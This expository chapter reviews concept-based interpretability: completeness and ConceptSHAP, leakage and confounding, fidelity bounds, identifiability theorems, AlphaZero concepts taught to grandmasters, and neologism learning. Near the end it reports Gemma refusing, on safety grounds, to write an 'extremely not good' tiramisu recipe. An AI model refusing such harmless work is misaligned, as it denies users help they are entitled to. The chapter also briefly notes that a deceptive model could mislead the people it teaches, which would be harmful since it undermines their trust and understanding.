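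The evidence that people could understand these concepts is weaker. Ten users saw four patches from a concept and chose which of three other patches belonged with them. They were right 73% of the time for the new method, 60% for k-means and 27% for PCA. Guessing would give 33%. But the study tested only three concepts per method, which gave 30 answers for each, so the new method beat k-means by only four answers.

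The third experiment explained a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. Four concepts, each representing runs of ten words, had a completeness of 0.97. Guessing is right half the time, so the concepts alone give an accuracy of about 0.89. That is impressive compression, but the task has only two classes, and a single number measuring how positive a review is could do about as well.

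In a more informative experiment, the researchers added five phrases from one concept to the end of every test review and recorded the network's average score, which was 0.516 before the change.

| Phrases added | Average score | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 (direct criticism, such as "worst" and "awful") | 0.103 | 0.280 |
| Concept 2 (milder negativity, such as "not" and "too") | 0.364 | 0.306 |
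| Concept 3 (mildly positive, often about the plot) | 0.594 | 0.174 |
| Concept 4 (strong praise, such as "excellent") | 0.678 | 0.141 |
| Random sentences | 0.498 | – |

Adding random sentences barely changed the score, so the effect came from the phrases' content, not the extra length. Concept 2 has the highest ConceptSHAP value, although its phrases had a much smaller effect than those of concept 1. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 picks up weakly negative reviews that concept 1 misses, which would add more to completeness.

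The four ConceptSHAP values sum to 0.901, but the efficiency axiom requires a sum of 0.97. The paper doesn't discuss the difference. It may come from the regression estimate, which need not satisfy the axiom exactly.

### Complete sets that explain little

A set of concepts can be complete and still useless as an explanation. When each class score is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, an analyst could use each class's weights, such as those for "zebra," as a concept vector. The concept scores would then contain the class scores, so the completeness would be 1 under the chapter's definition. But the explanation would be circular, because it would attribute the prediction "zebra" to a high score for "zebra."

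Yeh and colleagues note that even a random direction carries some predictive information. In the VGG-16 layer, 512 random directions would almost certainly determine all 512 numbers for each patch, so completeness would again be 1, even though nobody could say what any of the directions meant. The score is informative only when the set is small and people can understand its members.

These two requirements can conflict with completeness. Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery, a 2023 method, represents a concept by several directions at once. As Kůr and colleagues describe it, the method reconstructs activations exactly if it treats whatever the other concepts leave out as one more concept. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, credit the method with better completeness but find that its explanations can be hard to understand.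 Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality, point out that explanations in general are not necessarily more plausible to people when they describe a model more accurately.

Concept scores can also contain more information than their names suggest. If zebras typically scored 0.71 for "striped" and tigers 0.74, $g$ could distinguish them by a score that is supposed to record only stripes. Researchers call this information leakage. One proposed remedy was whitening, which makes the concept scores uncorrelated, but according to Yeh and colleagues it doesn't remove other kinds of dependence. Suppose one score is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and another is its square. Their correlation is zero, yet the first determines the second. The chapter reports a proposal to minimise the scores' mutual information instead,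 which measures every kind of dependence.

Leakage makes completeness too high. Confounding creates a different difficulty, in which better concepts can fall short of full completeness. Suppose people labelling photographs are readier to call an animal striped when the sun is bright. Sunlight then affects both the picture and the recorded concept. Mohammad Taha Bahadori and David Heckerman proposed separating the two influences with a model that the chapter sets out as follows, with $u$ for the confounder (here, sunlight) and $d$ for the debiased concept:

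$$d = f_1(y) + \varepsilon_1, \qquad c = d + r(u), \qquad x = f_2(u, d) + f_3(y) + \varepsilon_2.$$

The recorded concept $c$ is the debiased concept plus the effect of sunlight. The picture $x$ depends on sunlight, on the debiased concept and, through $f_3$, on the class $y$. The two $\varepsilon$ terms are noise. Because of $f_3$, the picture contains clues to the class that the debiased concept lacks, and a network trained on pictures can use them. Yeh and colleagues conclude that debiased concepts can never be fully complete. A completeness score of 0.8 might therefore mean that the analyst has missed a concept, or that the concepts are adequate and the network is using a spurious clue. In the second case, adding concepts until the score reaches 1 would be the wrong response.

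### Comparing outputs instead of accuracies

Counting correct labels can't distinguish two predictors that have equal accuracy but make different mistakes, so Kůr and colleagues compare the model's outputs directly. They define incompleteness as the smallest root-mean-square difference between the model's original outputs and any outputs computed from the concept scores. The root mean square is the square root of the average squared difference across inputs.

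Nobody can try every way of computing outputs from the concept scores, so the 2026 paper proves an upper limit. It treats concept discovery as an autoencoder, in which an encoder turns activations into concept scores and a decoder tries to turn them back. The reconstruction error is the typical distance between the original activations and the decoded ones. The fidelity error is the typical difference in output when the rest of the network receives the decoded activations. The theorem is

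$$\text{incompleteness} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} \;\le\; L \times \text{reconstruction error}.$$

The first inequality holds because decoding the scores and running the rest of the network is one way to compute outputs from them, and the best way can't be worse. The second assumes that the rest of the network is Lipschitz, which means that moving an activation by some distance never changes the output by more than $L$ times that distance. If $L$ is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the incompleteness is at most 0.2. If the reconstruction is perfect, the incompleteness is zero whatever $L$ is. Both inequalities apply to one distribution of inputs and require finite errors.

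Yeh and colleagues had proved a narrower result of this kind. PCA, which minimises reconstruction error, also maximises a version of completeness if the rest of the network preserves distances exactly and the model is always right. They called these assumptions "extremely stringent". The Lipschitz condition is much weaker, and many common networks satisfy it, but it gives a limit rather than an exact match.

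Kůr and colleagues compared the fidelity error with the limit on ResNet-50, using five discovery methods, including a sparse autoencoder, and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The error never exceeded the limit. It was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and about a tenth at the end of the last convolutional stage. The reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions with little effect on the output, while $L$ allows for the direction with the most effect. Fitting new ways to compute the outputs from the concept scores reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the decoder and the original network were already close to the best the researchers could find.

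A small error in the outputs can still change a classification if two classes have nearly equal scores. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that the classifier ResNet-34 had labelled correctly and replaced the activations with reconstructions from CRAFT, a popular discovery method that minimises reconstruction error. Accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%. They argue that a low reconstruction error gives no control over predictions. That is too strong for a fixed network, where $L$ is finite, but a low error gives little control if $L$ times the error exceeds the gaps between class scores.

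FACE, their own method, penalizes any difference between the class probabilities the network computes from the original activations and from the reconstructed ones. It kept the accuracy at 100% for every class in the same test. It also changed the explanations. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranked "head" as the most important concept, while FACE ranked "fur" first. Bhusal and colleagues concede that people may find "head" more intuitive, but consider it a mistake to assume that the network relies on the features people would choose.

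## What makes a concept understandable, and can a model teach people new ones?

The rabbit example suggests that measuring faithfulness can't show which concepts people will understand. Yeh and colleagues leave this problem open at the end of their chapter, asking why only some directions in activation space make sense to people, and whether a model that outperforms people could teach them its concepts through well-chosen training examples.

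They also ask how to extend the approach to tree models and how to find confounding concepts that nobody has thought of. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, so it has no layer of activations to search for a direction. Its output changes in jumps, so the slopes that TCAV counts would be zero almost everywhere. CaCE would still work, because it only compares outputs for altered inputs. Finding unknown confounders is harder, because even ICON provides only a hint that a concept is missing.

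### When people already have the words

A model is easiest to explain when users can already name what matters. The chapter's example is a program that plays Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player gathers jewels and kills enemies. People label moments in the game with concepts such as "skull on left", "left door closed" and "not on ladder". Researchers then use the concept scores to build a simplified symbolic model that gives each action preconditions and a cost.

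A user can now ask why the program didn't do something else, such as go left. The explanation is that going left requires "skull not on left" in the symbolic model, and there is a skull on the left. If the user suggests attacking instead, the explanation is that attacking with the skull on the left costs at least 500, while the program's plan costs 20. These answers are only as good as the symbolic model, and Yeh and colleagues concede that it may not be possible to approximate the program this way in more complex environments.

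In medicine, researchers used concept explanations to show that the texture of cell nuclei mattered to a network that detects tumour tissue in breast lymph node samples. A pathologist can compare that finding with what they already know. Yeh and colleagues think the approach has worked especially well for such professionals, who have an established set of concepts. But people supplied the concepts in both examples, so neither helps explain what makes a direction understandable.

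### When do the data determine a concept?

Ravikumar later co-wrote *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), which addresses the more tractable question of when data are enough to recover a concept unambiguously. If two directions fit the data equally well, an analyst has no good reason to give the concept's label to one rather than the other.

They assume that a hidden list of numbers, $z$, generates each picture $x$ through some function, $x = f(z)$. A concept is a linear map on $z$. In the simplest case it is a single direction $a$, and the picture's score for the concept is $a \cdot z$. If $a$ stands for redness, every picture with redness 5 satisfies $a \cdot z = 5$. The concept "small dark red object" combines two such directions, redness and size. Unlike the chapter's vectors, which belong to a network, these directions belong to a description of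 the data.

The analyst has a base dataset and several filtered versions of it, each selected for particular values of one or more concepts. The filtering is noisy, so a dataset selected for redness 5 favours pictures near 5 but also includes some further away. The concepts are identifiable if every choice of $f$, $z$ and directions that would produce the same datasets also gives the same concept scores, except that the concepts may be in a different order and their scores may differ in scale and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

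The theorem needs about $n + 2$ datasets for $n$ concepts, and the case of one concept shows roughly why. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. A dataset filtered for the value $b$ then differs from the base dataset by

$$\ln \frac{p_b(z)}{p(z)} = -\frac{(a\cdot z)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{b\,(a\cdot z)}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

If $\sigma = 1$ and we have two filtered datasets, one for redness 5 and one for redness 2, subtracting one equation from the other cancels the squared terms and leaves $3(a \cdot z)$ plus a constant. We can therefore recover a picture's redness, up to scale and zero point, from how much more common it is in one dataset than in the other.

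With $n$ concepts there are $n$ squared terms, and it takes at least $n + 1$ filtered datasets to cancel them all while keeping every linear term. The base dataset brings the total to $n + 2$. Five concepts need about seven datasets, even if $z$ has 1,000 numbers. Earlier methods that try to reconstruct the whole of $z$ would need about 1,000. (The base dataset drops out of the subtraction in the example, and Rajendran and colleagues expect that $n + 1$ datasets could be enough under suitable assumptions.)

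The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The function $f$ is differentiable and never turns two different lists $z$ into the same picture.
- The concepts are linearly independent directions, and each appears in at least one filtered dataset.
- The filtering noise is normally distributed, which produces the squared and linear terms above.
- The datasets vary enough for the squared terms to cancel without the linear ones.
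- For any two concepts, each appears in some filtered dataset without the other.

The last assumption rules out an extreme version of the red triangles in Elements. If every dataset that selects for "red" also selected for "triangle", the theorem could not guarantee that the two concepts would be separated.

Rajendran and colleagues tested the theory on small synthetic problems, with two to four concepts and three to eight hidden numbers. The recovered scores accounted for 94–99% of the variation in the true ones. It is less clear whether the theory's assumptions suit language. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) object that text is discrete, not continuous as the theorem assumes, and that different hidden causes can produce the same sentence. "This is amazing!" might express several combinations of emotions, and the words may not reveal a speaker's intent. Liu,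 Gong and colleagues drop both assumptions and prove a weaker, approximate result. Under certain conditions, the activations of a model trained to predict the next word are close to a linear function of the log probabilities of the hidden concepts.

Neither theorem explains what makes a concept understandable. In Rajendran and colleagues' version, people get understandable concepts back because they chose understandable filters. The mathematics would also work for a direction that mixed redness, size and the time of day, if somebody could filter for it.

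Sparse autoencoders make this gap more obvious. They rebuild each activation of a language model from only a few directions in a long learned list. The directions come without names, so someone has to work out what each one means. Liu and colleagues propose judging an autoencoder against linear probes, which should set the upper limit on its performance. This standard is sensible for concepts people have already labelled, but it can't distinguish a meaningless direction from a concept nobody has named. It also doesn't test whether a person shown a direction's strongest examples would see what those examples have in common.

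### Finding chess concepts that people lack

Kim has also looked for concepts that people don't have yet. She pictures two overlapping circles, $H$ for what humans know and $M$ for what machines know. TCAV works in the overlap, since it tests a machine for a concept that humans already have. The part of $M$ outside $H$ would include whatever led the Go program AlphaGo to play move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, a move that surprised Lee and the commentators.

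Chess gives some evidence for both regions. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human concepts and its activations. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%. They interpret the drop as a drift towards "alien" representations, but it shows only that the human concepts become harder to read, not what replaces them.

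*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to extract such concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to people. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2025.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The idea was that such positions would involve things AlphaZero had learned late. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, so each position came with a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector $v$ that separates them:

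$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activation at the same point in an inferior line. The concept score must be higher in the preferred line at every such point. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so a working version needs to require some positive gap. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, makes most of them zero. For a plan meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

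Most of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so they had to pass two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught, using as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on less than 20% of the concept's positions. The student trained on some of those positions and was tested on others. The concept passed only if this student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

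The novelty filter measured how well each remaining vector could be rebuilt from two sets of directions, one derived from AlphaZero's games and one from human games. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions always rebuilt it better, and 27.1% failed. Of every 1,000 candidates, fewer than 20 would survive both filters. But because the novelty score is based on games, it could count an idea as new when grandmasters already understand it but seldom get to play it.

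### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles took part. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

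| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The journal gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, apparently by dividing both scores by 16.) The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

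Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. Whole-number changes in the pattern they describe should give a standard error of at least 0.3 across 13 concepts, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

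Practice could explain some or all of the improvement. The article describes no control group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions, although the experiment with the machine student had this control. After a dozen puzzles with surprising answers, a strong player might start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and reply that elite players routinely look for such moves. That is plausible, but a player who had just discovered what kind of move solves the puzzles might also jump from 0 to 5, as the first player did. In the machine experiment, training on a concept's positions also improved play on random positions, so some of what players learn from the puzzles may be general.

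One concept shows how hard it is to say what the players learned. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and only then retreated to e3. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would have lost without that weakness. A second puzzle for the same concept involved a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on this concept and called one of the ideas "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. So a person may sometimes be able to use a concept that nobody can state.

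### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will need new words for such concepts, because existing words encourage confirmation bias. For example, researchers found a neuron whose activity roughly tracked the sentiment of a text and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name makes it easy to forget that what the neuron tracks may differ systematically from human sentiment. With a new word, people are more likely to look for the differences, and they can still combine it with the rest of the language.

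Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent. Each training example has a prompt containing the word, a preferred response and a rejected one.

Two of their three experiments taught human concepts to Gemma, a Google language model. With ordinary instructions, Gemma never met the requested lengths of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words on the test prompts, but it often did when a new word replaced "ensure". A second new word made Gemma's answers more varied, which greatly improved its odds of guessing a number from 1 to 9. Without that word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number.

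Only the third experiment tried to convey a concept from the machine to humans. Gemma scored its own responses out of 5, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Responses averaged 3.8 when the prompt used this word to ask for "extremely good" ones, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not good" ones. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and the responses it scored lowest were in fact often refusals.

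One objection is that ordinary language can already describe this by saying that Gemma gives refusals low marks. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may always be possible, but argue that it would be as clumsy as describing a house every time we wanted to mention one. This is a good argument for having a short word, but it doesn't show that people will understand what the word stands for. The experiment didn't test whether anyone could predict Gemma's scores better after seeing the word in use.

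A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), asked models to explain their new words. For a word trained on incorrect answers, one explanation included the phrase "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers tested whether putting such explanations into a prompt produced the same behaviour as the new words. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that look unrelated to a person but have a similar effect on a model. An explanation can therefore pass the test without helping a person understand the new word.

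### Models as teachers

A grandmaster studying AlphaZero's moves can't ask it questions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose using language models that can answer. In agentic interpretability, a model holds a long conversation with a user, tracks what the user knows, and offers help without waiting for the right question. They imagine a talking version of AlphaZero that would notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and would set puzzles just beyond the player's ability.

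The examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive model could mislead its student, so they recommend inspecting a model's internals for high-stakes safety work. They also acknowledge that even an honest model may have little insight into why it behaves as it does, much as native speakers can talk fluently without being able to state the rules of grammar, and that conversations vary, which makes controlled comparisons hard.

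They suggest testing whether the person can predict the concept in new cases. After discussing what the model treats as a good response, for example, the user would try to predict how it would judge responses they hadn't seen. In chess, the player would have to recognise whether a new position involved the concept. The four grandmasters only had to find the move, so they were not tested on this.
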